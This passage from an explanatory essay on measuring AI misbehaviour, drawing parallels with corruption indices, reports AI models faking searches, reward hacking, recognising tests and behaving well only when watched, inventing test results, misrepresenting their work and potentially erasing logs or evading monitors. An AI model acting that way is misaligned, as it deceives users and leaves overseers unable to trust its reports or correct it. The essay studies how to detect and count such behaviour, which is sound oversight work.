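Here p is the forecast rate, K is the number of cases found and N is the number of replies checked. A lower score is better. For GPT-5.4, replay scored better than the simple forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if replay were no better, a result at least this good would occur by chance about two times in three.

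The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. GPT-5.2 did this 11 times per 100,000 replies. Replay predicted that the rate would fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but it rose to 35.2, about three times the earlier rate and 21 times the forecast. Without this category, replay's average score would have been nearly as good as the other forecast's.

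To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The rates should have matched those in real use, but they didn't for calculator hacking and several other categories. So most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. The researchers suspect the software that generated the replies, which they say they have since fixed. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

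OpenAI emphasises that replay was closer than the simple forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where accuracy mattered most. In the other nine categories, replay was closer in only three. A developer can't know before release which categories will change that much. Picking them afterwards also favours replay, because it selects the cases in which the simple forecast, that nothing will change, was badly wrong.

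Replay's forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the outcomes, on a logarithmic scale and with three releases combined, but this figure also calls for caution. Some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the outcomes. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of roughly 0.87 for the simple forecast and almost the same for replay.

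The researchers registered their first predictions on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the simulation and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later found two mistakes in the figures they were comparing replay with, both of which had made replay look better.

| Version of the forecasts | Better than the previous rates | Better than the difficult prompts |
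|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, outcomes not yet seen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected, outcomes seen | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

In the final version, the p-value for the comparison between replay and the difficult prompts is just below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers say this shouldn't count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. Together, the three published versions suggest that replay probably predicts rates better than the difficult prompts do, but nobody has yet shown that it does better than assuming no change.

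Agents are harder to replay than chats because an agent's next step depends on what its tools return. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff, the researchers used another model to simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge shown a real and a simulated session side by side took the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. When the simulating model had a copy of the code, the original session and records of past tool responses, that rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers used this method to forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.5, but did not report how those forecasts turned out.

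### Whether models know they are being tested

An undercover test works only if the official doesn't know it is a test. To check whether this holds for AI tests, the researchers showed transcripts of GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. For each of six kinds of standard test, it classed between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts as tests. The signs of a test were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations it misclassified, users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

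Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, and otherwise misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 conversations. It would look almost flawless in standard tests. In real use it would misbehave in about 9.5 of every 100,000 conversations, because it would sometimes suspect a test there too, and replay would show nearly the same rate. This is the best argument for replay, and it holds even if the forecasts need much improvement.

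But a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, or act differently because of it. So the researchers also had graders read GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that the model was being evaluated, and for any reasoning about oversight, such as how someone would check its work. The graders then estimated how much the reasoning about oversight had influenced the model's decisions.

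| | Real use | Replay | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an evaluation | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 61.9% | 76.0% |
| Average influence of that reasoning, from 0 to 100 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 50.5 | 72.7 |

Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task. The tests for it were completely recognisable, yet the model's reasoning mentioned an evaluation in only about 1 run in 80. The 26.8% rate for scheming tests comes almost entirely from one of the 15 scheming tests, which supplied more than half of the runs and where the model mentioned an evaluation 44% of the time. In eight of the other scheming tests, it never mentioned one.

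Recognition probably matters little in some tests. The detector identified 99.9% of the problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, but reasoning about oversight had an average influence of only 0.25 out of 100 on these problems. A model that recognises a maths exam still has to solve the problems, but it can pass a test of honesty or obedience just by behaving well during the test, so recognition is a much more serious problem in those tests.

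The influence scores are suggestive at best, because they are a grader's reading of what the model wrote and don't measure what it would have done if it had believed the situation was real. A better experiment would compare the model's behaviour on the same task with and without the clues that the situation isn't real. A model that suspects a test might behave better because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks no real person can be harmed.

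### What red-teaming finds that replay can't

Replay, like any random sample, is of little use for rare failures. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A replay of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs in one conversation in 10 million. A red-teamer who suspects such a failure can write prompts aimed at it and may find it in an afternoon.

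One such finding is enough to act on, as with a recorded incident, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this kind of red-teaming, which they call an "existence proof", from their criticism. Police forces benefit similarly from testing officers they suspect. If an officer has a reputation for stealing from crime scenes, a staged burglary with valuables left out may show whether the reputation is deserved.

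Averages are also the wrong measure when someone is trying to make the model fail. Ordinary users send whatever messages they need, so the average over real messages describes their risk well. An attacker can try hundreds of messages to find one that works, then pass it on to others. If a model gives out instructions for a weapon on 1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 392 attempts will almost certainly get them. The share of requests that succeed at least once in several hundred attempts is a sensible measure of this danger, as long as nobody compares it with a single-attempt rate.

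Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that no earlier model had. If a new model can make payments, nobody will have asked its predecessor to make one, so replay will contain almost no cases in which the new model could send money to the wrong person. Testers can invent such cases before release, but they will have to guess which ones customers will run into.

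## How disclosure, publicity and reporting rules change the counts

A red-team failure rate rises when testers make more attempts, even if the model stays the same. Counts of corruption and of AI incidents can also rise because prosecutors, journalists or engineers looked harder, or fall because somebody with an interest in the result found a way to lower them.

### Brazil's score during Operation Car Wash

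From 2014, Brazilian investigators in Operation Car Wash (Lava Jato) uncovered huge bribery schemes that eventually involved dozens of countries. Brazil scored 35 on the 2018 Corruption Perceptions Index, its lowest score in seven years and 8 points below the world average. Transparency International's *Structural reforms are the answer to Brazil’s continuous decline on the CPI* (2019) accepts as a limitation of the index that a country's score can get worse, at least at first, when it uncovers more corruption.

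Transparency International doesn't attribute the whole decline to publicity. President Michel Temer's government neglected reform, and in 2017 Temer pardoned several people convicted in the investigation. Raters could reasonably have marked Brazil down for that. We can't separate the two explanations using Brazil's score alone, because the scandals and the inaction came in the same years.

### Investigations and opinion in China

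China's anti-corruption campaign allows a better test, because some provinces had many more investigations than others. *How corruption investigations undermine regime support*, by Wang and Dickson, uses interviews with 3,874 adults in 2010, before the campaign, and another 4,128 in the same places in 2014. Wang and Dickson counted the investigations in each province between the two surveys, using a public database where people could look up the number for their home area. The average was about 200 per province, and several provinces had nearly 400.

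They used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change in opinion where there were many investigations − change where there were few

Interviewers asked how far people agreed that "in general, public officials are honest", on a scale from 1 to 4. For every additional 200 investigations, the average answer fell by 0.16, or about 7% of the mean. Support for the central Communist Party fell by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 10. These estimates exclude the effect of anything that changed opinion equally across China.

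The method assumes that opinion would have moved in parallel in all provinces without the campaign. Wang and Dickson found no sign of diverging trends in support for the Party between 2008 and 2010, and the provinces with more investigations hadn't been measurably more corrupt beforehand. But these checks can't rule out that investigators went where corruption grew after 2010. The result on honesty also covers only 25 provinces, and it is significant only at the 10% level once the analysis includes personal characteristics such as age and education.

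Investigations reduced support for the Party in provinces where people had thought fairly well of officials, but made no difference where opinion was already low. This suggests that people were learning from the news, and their new opinions may well have been more accurate. But a researcher who used opinion to track corruption would have concluded that it was growing fastest where the government was punishing it most.

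Gorodnichenko, Sologoub and Fedyk (2026), in *The Word Is Not Enough*, express the problem as a pair of equations:

media coverage = a × corruption + b × enforcement

convictions = c × corruption + d × enforcement

If investigations give reporters more to write about, b is above zero, and a rise in coverage could come from more corruption or more enforcement. The same is true of a rise in convictions. Someone with both figures could separate the two causes only if they knew all four coefficients.

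Gorodnichenko and colleagues ran an experiment with more than 7,000 Ukrainians in early 2024 to see how people interpret such news. They told randomly chosen groups about successful prosecutions, the extent of corruption, or both. News of prosecutions made people think the anti-corruption agencies were more effective, and the effect was still present two months later. The news didn't change how much corruption people thought there was.

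The Ukrainian and Chinese results conflict less than they seem to. Although only 10% to 15% of Ukrainians had experienced corruption, about 80% already considered it the country's biggest problem, so one more case was unlikely to shock them. A single message is also a much weaker influence than several years of arrests on the news.

In *Exploring the dynamics of corruption perceptions in sustained anti-corruption campaigns*, Pan, Shu and Ye point to growing evidence that investigations worsen perceptions of corruption in the short run and improve them in the long run. The score of a country that seriously fights corruption could therefore fall for some years before it rises.

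### How China kept its place in a World Bank ranking

Governments can also gain from a better score, and some can influence the organisation that produces it. The World Bank's Doing Business report ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. It didn't measure corruption, but it shows what can happen to a ranking that matters to the countries in it.

After staff reported irregularities in 2020, the World Bank (2020) corrected the data for four countries. It then hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) report in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* that a finished draft of *Doing Business 2018* ranked China 85th, down from 78th. China's own score had improved, but similarly ranked countries had improved more. Senior Chinese officials had been complaining about the ranking,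 and the Bank was negotiating with its members for more capital.

The Bank's leaders looked for a way to improve China's position. Adding Hong Kong's data would have lifted it to 70th, but they rejected this for political reasons. Using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results would have helped other countries too. So a few of the report's managers looked for individual items that were open to reasonable doubt. Experts disagreed, for example, about how much credit China deserved for a law on secured loans. The managers changed three of these items, which raised China's score by nearly one point and its rank by seven places, back to 78th.

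For the 2020 edition, staff changed Saudi Arabia's data so that it would overtake Jordan as the most improved country. Saudi officials had complained about the previous year's results, and their government was also paying the Bank for advice.

Machen and colleagues don't accuse any government of improper conduct. They describe Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, as directly involved in the changes for China. Georgieva rejected the findings about her role, according to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*. The World Bank ended the Doing Business report in September 2021 (World Bank, 2021).

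The managers chose each change to China's data because it was easy to defend. The bias came from looking only for changes that would help China. A developer that grades its own model has the same freedom. As the grader example showed, a tiny change in the assumed specificity can change the estimated rate of misbehaviour several times over. A developer could try several reasonable assumptions and publish the lowest result without stating a false number. Fixing the method before seeing the results, as OpenAI's researchers tried to do when they registered their forecasts, removes much of this freedom.

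### Why 21 incidents to 3 isn't a ranking

An AI company can look good in an incident count by publishing less, without altering any data. By June 2026, METR's catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contained 44 cases in which agents had clearly acted against their users' intentions. These include the 21 cases from Anthropic's documents and three from OpenAI's mentioned earlier. Another 18 came from METR's own tests, and companies shared the other two anonymously.

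The sevenfold difference could come entirely from how much each company discloses. The catalogue would look the same if each company's agents had caused 1,000 such incidents, and Anthropic had described 2.1% of them and OpenAI 0.3%. It would also look the same if OpenAI's agents had caused 10,000 and the company had described 0.03%.

The counts also depend on how much detail companies publish, because METR included only incidents that a document described fully enough. Five cases of dishonesty add five incidents to the catalogue if the company describes each one, but none if it mentions only "rare cases of dishonesty". This makes even a single company's models hard to compare. Of Anthropic's 21 incidents, 13 involved Mythos Preview, seven Opus 4.7 and one Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview may have the most because it misbehaved more or because Anthropic wrote more about it.

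METR compiled the incident catalogue for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment behind that report. The catalogue has no incidents from public documents for Google or Meta, but this is weak evidence of how their agents behave.

METR acknowledges most of these limits. It says it can't rule out that companies missed or did not disclose much more severe incidents, and that many public descriptions contain too little information to grade well. It also found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests but included only the cases that seemed most interesting after a quick review.

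METR's catalogue of 44 cases was built largely from what companies found in their logs, so an agent that erased its logs would be much less likely to appear in it. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. That is probably true of these 44, but it is less reassuring about cases outside the catalogue.

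### The cost of writing failures down

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies would add their own incidents to a shared record. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, explains why, eight years later, this has mostly not happened. People who sue for damages have to show harm, and their lawyers could use a company's own detailed account of a failure and its causes against it, so the companies that understand AI failures best have the most reason not to document them. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were waiting for the outcome.

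Companies collect complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". McGregor advises companies to also have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements in a way that doesn't increase the company's liability. This would probably make products safer, but it wouldn't give outsiders anything more to count.

Companies also have some reasons to publish. The Future of Life Institute's safety grades, for example, depend partly on disclosure, so the same document can raise both Anthropic's grade and its number of recorded incidents. Anthropic's disclosure of the false police tip added to the record against it. Treating such records as a score penalises companies that search their logs and publish what they find.

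### What a legal duty to report would change

A law can make silence more expensive. In the later version of their paper on incident reporting, Wei and Heim (2026) list China, the EU, California and South Korea as the only places that had adopted reporting duties specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025. These are the main Western rules:

| Rule | Who must report | Which events | To whom |
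|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, including violations of rights | National regulators or the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Certain safety and security incidents | The state government |
| New York's bill, as drafted in 2025 | Large AI developers | Safety incidents | The state attorney general |

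The EU's reporting duty for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect when Wei and Heim wrote. New York has since enacted an amended version of its bill. None of the three rules requires companies to report how much their systems are used, such as the number of conversations or tasks, alongside the incidents.

The European and Californian rules also have high thresholds. McGregor notes that they cover only the most serious or safety-critical cases. As enacted, California's law covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring only if the deception happens outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Neither an invented test result nor the false tip to the Philadelphia police would qualify.

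A legal duty to report incidents mainly raises the share of known incidents that a company reports. Suppose a company's agents cause 10,000 serious incidents in a year. Its monitors detect 5% of them, or 500, and it voluntarily publishes 2% of those, or 10. If a new law makes it report 80% of the incidents it detects, the count rises from 10 to 400, even though the agents' behaviour hasn't changed.

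The next year, the company doubles the share of incidents its monitors notice to 10% and halves the number of incidents to 5,000. It again notices 500 and reports 400, so the count reflects neither improvement. If it had instead left the number of incidents at 10,000 and let its monitors notice only 2.5% of them, it would have reported 200 and looked much safer. A duty to report known incidents can therefore give a company a reason to know less, unless the law also requires it to look for incidents.

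Other industries have tried both mandatory and voluntary reporting. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares nine of them in the United States, including aviation, medicine and nuclear power. Vague rules give companies room to avoid reporting. When American regulators asked car makers for documents about safety defects, some denied that the problems were defects or were related to safety. One later recalled cars for the problems the regulators had identified.

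Wei and Heim also describe research on data breaches, which found that consumers' complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% where states required companies to report breaches to the attorney general. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by about 13%. These results suggest that a duty to report can change companies' behaviour and not only what they report, since the complaints came from consumers.

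Punishment and learning are hard to combine in one reporting system, because people who expect a fine have little reason to volunteer information. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that governments may need separate systems. Their main example of a system for learning is in American aviation, where pilots and other staff report problems to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and regulators mostly can't use the reports as grounds for punishment. NASA has received more than 2 million reports since the 1970s.

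But when the American railways copied this arrangement, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much keener, because they compete fiercely and already share little about their models. Like a complaint site, even a popular voluntary system wouldn't show how often incidents happen. It would be useful because it collects reports of near misses, which companies can learn from before anyone gets hurt.

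Outside auditors could check what companies leave out, and AI companies have promised under a White House accord to appoint such auditors by 31 December 2026. Agreeing to inspection is different from having a duty to report particular incidents or the amount of use to the public. The auditors would help with measurement if they could draw their own random sample of production traffic and compare it with the incidents the company had recorded. If they only confirmed that the company had a reporting procedure, they would be checking much the same kind of evidence as the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. The Doing Business affair is also a warning about auditors who depend on the goodwill of those they assess.

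### When a rising count is good news

A count can rise for a good reason if people are finding or reporting a larger share of incidents while the incidents themselves become no more common. This happened with formal bribery procedures in Nigeria, and readers could tell because a household survey had counted the bribes separately. For AI, the total alone can't distinguish better detection from worse behaviour, but more detailed figures might, as in this invented example:

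| | Year 1 | Year 2, if detection improved | Year 2, if behaviour got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of serious harm | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Reports of near misses and minor faults | 90 | 290 | 270 |
| Total reports | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Misbehaviour per 100,000 randomly sampled tasks | 20 | 15 | 60 |
| Typical delay between event and report | 60 days | 10 days | 60 days |

People tend to notice serious harm even without good monitoring, so better detection mostly adds near misses and minor faults to the count. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If an AI company's total number of reported incidents triples while its serious cases stay level, better detection is a more likely explanation than worse behaviour. A shorter delay between an incident and its report also suggests that the company is watching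 more closely.

But both signs are easy to manipulate. A company could file hundreds of trivial reports quickly and leave out a few serious ones. The random sample is the most reliable evidence in the table, provided the company chooses and grades the conversations the same way each year. If it switches to a better grader, it should run the old and new graders on the same conversations so readers can see how much of the change in results comes from the switch.

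The share of incidents missing from a count also limits how far better reporting can raise it. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that American aviation's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Perfect reporting could raise that count by only about 10%, so a doubling would mean that planes were hitting wildlife more often or that more planes were flying. The AI Incident Database captures so few of the conversations in which chatbots mishandle self-harm that its count could grow a thousandfold without chatbots behaving any worse.

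## Combining sources that share errors

Opinions, surveys, case counts and tests all have faults, but combining several of them can cancel out the faults if each source errs in a different way. If one expert rates a country too harshly and another too leniently, their average will probably be close to the truth. But if both experts formed their view from the same newspaper article, the average will contain the article's mistakes.

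### How the World Bank weights its sources

The World Bank's corruption index, Control of Corruption, is one of six Worldwide Governance Indicators. Together they draw on 35 sources, including household surveys, surveys of firms and expert ratings, and cover more than 200 economies. Transparency International gives each of its sources equal weight, but the World Bank tries to work out how accurate each one is. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, describe the model:

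source's rating = a + b × (true level + error)

The true level is how well the country controls corruption, which nobody can observe. The numbers a and b convert it to the source's own scale, since one source may give most countries between 6 and 10 while another uses the whole range from 0 to 10. The error includes raters' mistakes and the differences that arise when a source asks about only part of the problem, such as corruption among elected officials.

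The World Bank reverses the conversion to put all the ratings on one scale, where the world average is about 0 and most countries fall between −2.5 and 2.5. It then combines them, giving each source this weight:

weight = (1 ÷ source's error variance) ÷ (1 + sum of 1 ÷ error variance for all the country's sources)

Suppose two accurate sources, each with an error variance of 0.5, rate a country at 1.0 and 0.8, and a poor source with an error variance of 2 rates it at −0.5. The accurate sources get weights of 0.36 each and the poor one gets 0.09, so the estimate is about 0.61. The remaining 0.18 goes to the world average, which pulls the estimate towards the middle when a country has few good sources. The 90% margin of error is ±0.70.

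Since nobody knows the true level of corruption, the World Bank has to estimate each source's error variance from the ratings themselves. It treats a source that agrees closely with the others as accurate and gives it more weight than one that often disagrees.

The latest major revision of the method, from December 2025, kept this principle. The World Bank used to set the world average to zero every year, so a country could improve only relative to others. It now lets the average change and also gives each country a score from 0 to 100. For Control of Corruption, the world average has stayed at or slightly below 50 since 1996, with no clear trend. The World Bank also added three household surveys and dropped three sources, two of them because a single government produced them.

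Jiang and colleagues checked how much the results depend on which sources they included and how they weighted them. Leaving out any one source gave scores that correlated at 0.96 or higher with the full version, and weighting all sources equally gave 0.97 or higher. This suggests that no single source distorts the results much. But leaving out one source at a time can't reveal a bias that all the sources share, because the remaining sources still have it.

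### What ten opinions are worth

Let each source's error have a variance of 1, and let r be the correlation between any two sources' errors. For the average of n sources,

error variance = (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n

| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the average of ten sources | Equivalent number of independent sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
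| 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

If the errors correlate at 0.5, the average of ten sources is slightly less accurate than the average of two independent ones. Adding another 90 sources of the same kind would reduce the error variance of the average only from 0.55 to 0.505 times that of a single source.

Shared errors also make the World Bank's method understate its uncertainty, because it can't distinguish them from real differences in corruption. Suppose countries' true levels of corruption also have a variance of 1. Sources with independent errors would then correlate at 0.5. If the errors instead correlate at 0.5, the sources correlate at 0.75, and the model treats this closer agreement as a sign that they are all accurate. With ten such sources, it would give a standard error of about 0.18 when the real one is about 0.62.

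### Whether raters copy one another

Knack (2006) argued in *Measuring Corruption in Eastern Europe and Central Asia* that the index's expert sources are far from independent, because raters often consult each other's scores and sometimes adjust their own when these differ too much from the rest. Even raters who don't look at others' scores may rely on the same publications.

The International Country Risk Guide, a commercial product that rates countries every month for investors, appears to have copied from Transparency International's index. It usually changes very few ratings, and in October 2001 it changed one. In November it changed more than 50, and the correlation between its ratings and Transparency International's latest index rose from 0.72 to 0.91. The publisher never answered Knack's requests for an explanation, so copying is only an inference, but the publisher's own research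 would be unlikely to move so many ratings closer to one index in a single month.

If raters copy one another, weighting sources by agreement gives the copies too much influence. In the World Bank's indices for 2002 and 2004, Nations in Transit, an expert rating of former communist countries, had 24 times the weight of a survey of firms in mostly the same countries. The firms' answers about bribes were much less likely to depend on published ratings, but they agreed less with the experts, so the model treated them as less accurate. Knack suggested giving each type of source equal weight, so that adding another expert rating wouldn't further reduce the influence of the only survey.

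Transparency International's equal weights don't solve the problem either. Its 2002 score for Iceland used six sources, but these were three yearly rounds each of two surveys of business executives. In such a small country, many of the same people probably answered both surveys.

In *The Worldwide Governance Indicators Project*, Kaufmann (2007) replied for the World Bank index's producers that sources with similar information are unlikely to make exactly the same errors, and that they may agree because they are right. Both points are fair, because averaging still helps a little when errors correlate at 0.5, and accurate raters would agree with each other.

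The producers also tested whether commercial raters copied each other. They reasoned that copying would make the raters agree more with each other than with surveys of business people, and they found no such pattern for five of the six indicators. But the test used the same two executive surveys that were used in Iceland's score. Knack had argued that these were less independent than other surveys of firms, because they favour executives with international experience, who are more likely to know the published ratings.

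The 2025 revision removes the most obvious copying by excluding expert ratings that explicitly draw on existing data, but it can't exclude every rater who reads the same news. Comparing raters with each other won't show how much reading the same news matters, because they can all be wrong in the same way. The experts in Razafindrakoto and Roubaud's study, for example, agreed with the index but were wrong about people's experience of bribery.

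### Panels of AI graders

Developers who use language models to grade conversations have the same problem. Taking a vote among several graders corrects fewer mistakes when the graders tend to make the same ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten graders on 1,133 pairs of answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.206, so together they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent graders. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.39, and nine graders were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

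Choosing graders from different model families doesn't remove the shared errors, according to *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) says that when one model grades another, the grader marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. This inflates the scores of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company.

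A unanimous panel can be wrong without showing any sign of it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that shared errors leave no contradiction to detect when they are consistent with each other.

### Predicting misbehaviour from public chats

A weak measure can be useful once somebody has checked it against a better one. OpenAI's replay method, in which a new model answers old conversations, normally uses traffic that outsiders can't see. OpenAI researchers tested WildChat as a public substitute in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026). WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, when people got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

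Sheahan and Carroll picked about 100,000 WildChat conversations at random, had five recent OpenAI models write a new final reply to each, and measured the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour. They compared these with the same models' rates in real ChatGPT use. The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the real rate. If the WildChat rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

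This is precise enough to tell a common fault from a very rare one, since the rates spanned four orders of magnitude. It is less useful for choosing between models. In a similar test with three models, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that estimates from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

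Sheahan and Carroll linked six kinds of misbehaviour to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting how much work the model had completed. The prediction errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the other kinds. A few very large errors probably account for much of the difference, since 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11.

WildChat contains few long tasks in which an agent could misbehave, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. The real rates also came from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, which includes far less agent work than OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, so WildChat could be an even less reliable guide to coding agents.

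The two rates in this comparison may also share an error, because automated graders judged both the WildChat replies and the real ones. If the graders missed half of all invented facts, both measured rates would be half the true rates and would still agree. The study is good evidence that old public chats can partly replace current private ones, but someone would have to check the graders separately.

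### When two rankings agree

Sheahan and Carroll also compared models from different companies. They gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asked GPT-5.4 whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned. They compared the ranking with one from Petri, an automated audit tool from Anthropic. Petri generates conversations designed to bring out severe misbehaviour, such as deceiving people or undermining oversight. For the 11 models in both rankings, the rank correlation was 0.97, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order.

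Such close agreement is surprising, because a model has little opportunity to undermine oversight in everyday chats. About 3% of the sampled WildChat conversations contained only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and aren't sure which is correct. The first is that models that behave well in ordinary chats may also behave well when the stakes are high. If so, a cheap test on public chats would reveal something about severe risks. The second is that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, which also occur in Petri's conversations. Both tests would then measure much the same general quality.

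An invented example shows how two tests could agree and still be wrong about severe misbehaviour:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in 10,000 public chats | 300 | 100 |
| Ordinary faults in 10,000 audit conversations | 2,000 | 800 |
| Severe misbehaviour in 10,000 audit conversations | 10 | 100 |
| Audit total | 2,010 | 900 |

The public chats and the audit total both rank B as safer, although B commits severe misbehaviour ten times as often. Researchers could check for this problem by ranking models only on Petri's results for severe behaviour and seeing whether WildChat still gives the same order. They should also compare models of about the same age, because if newer models do better on almost everything, any two tests will rank a mixture of old and new models similarly. Even if the tests agree on severe behaviour, researchers would still need evidence from real use to know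 whether either test predicts severe misbehaviour there.

Another concern is that an OpenAI model graded OpenAI's models alongside its competitors'. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that the grader may have been biased towards OpenAI's models. They repeated the grading with o3 and got almost the same ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias.

### Estimating what both sources missed

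Biologists have a way to estimate how many animals they haven't seen, called capture–recapture. If they mark 100 fish in a lake, and 20 of the 80 fish in a later catch have marks, then about a quarter of all the fish are marked and the lake holds about 400. For any two lists of cases,

total ≈ n1 × n2 ÷ overlap

where n1 and n2 are the lengths of the lists and the overlap is the number of cases in both. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies the method to incomplete logs of AI agents and sets out six conditions for using it. The basic formula assumes that a case in one list is no more likely than any other case to be in the other list.

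Suppose a company's monitor flags 1,000 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, and employees report 200 of the same cases. The capture-recapture formula estimates the total as 1,000 × 200 ÷ 200 = 1,000, which would mean the monitor missed nothing. Employees' reports at OpenAI overlapped with its internal monitor's flags in the same way.

But the monitor and the employees may both catch only the obvious cases. Agents could also have invented test results in another 4,000 sessions without anyone noticing, and the two lists would look exactly the same. The formula can fail badly even when both sources catch a few of the subtle cases:

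| | Obvious cases | Subtle cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real number | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Monitor flags | 900 | 200 | 1,100 |
| Employees report | 200 | 40 | 240 |
| In both lists | 180 | 2 | 182 |

The formula gives 1,100 × 240 ÷ 182, or about 1,450, when applied to the totals, which is less than a third of the real number. It gives the right answers when applied to each group separately, with 900 × 200 ÷ 180 = 1,000 for obvious cases and 200 × 40 ÷ 2 = 4,000 for subtle ones. So a company should separate the two groups before using the formula, if it can. The estimate for subtle cases would still be very rough, because an overlap of one case instead of two would give 8,000, and an overlap of three about 2,700.

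False alarms cause a different error. If half of the monitor's 1,000 flags were mistaken and all 200 employee reports were correct, the formula should give 500. People therefore need to check the flags before applying the formula. A third list, such as customer complaints, can help researchers estimate how much the other two depend on each other, but adding more lists can't reveal a case that none of the sources could catch. When the sources tend to notice the same cases, the estimate should be treated as a minimum.

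### Calibrating a cheap measure

A company can still use a cheap public measure if it first finds out how wrong the measure tends to be. For several models already in use, it could replay public conversations and also audit a random sample of real traffic. People should read some of the conversations in the audit, including ones the grader didn't flag, so that the two rates don't simply share the grader's mistakes. For one kind of misbehaviour, the results might look like this:

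| Released model | Public replay, per 100,000 replies | Audited traffic, per 100,000 replies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 2.0 |
| B | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| C | 40 | 100 | 2.5 |

If a new model misbehaves 16 times per 100,000 replies in the public replay, the average ratio of 2 gives a forecast of 32 per 100,000 in real use. The lowest and highest ratios give a range of 24 to 40. Three models are too few to put much trust in that range, so a cautious company would widen it.

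The company should do this separately for each kind of misbehaviour, because WildChat's errors differed so much from one kind to another. Other developers would also need their own calibration. WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* warns that it may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than other companies' models.

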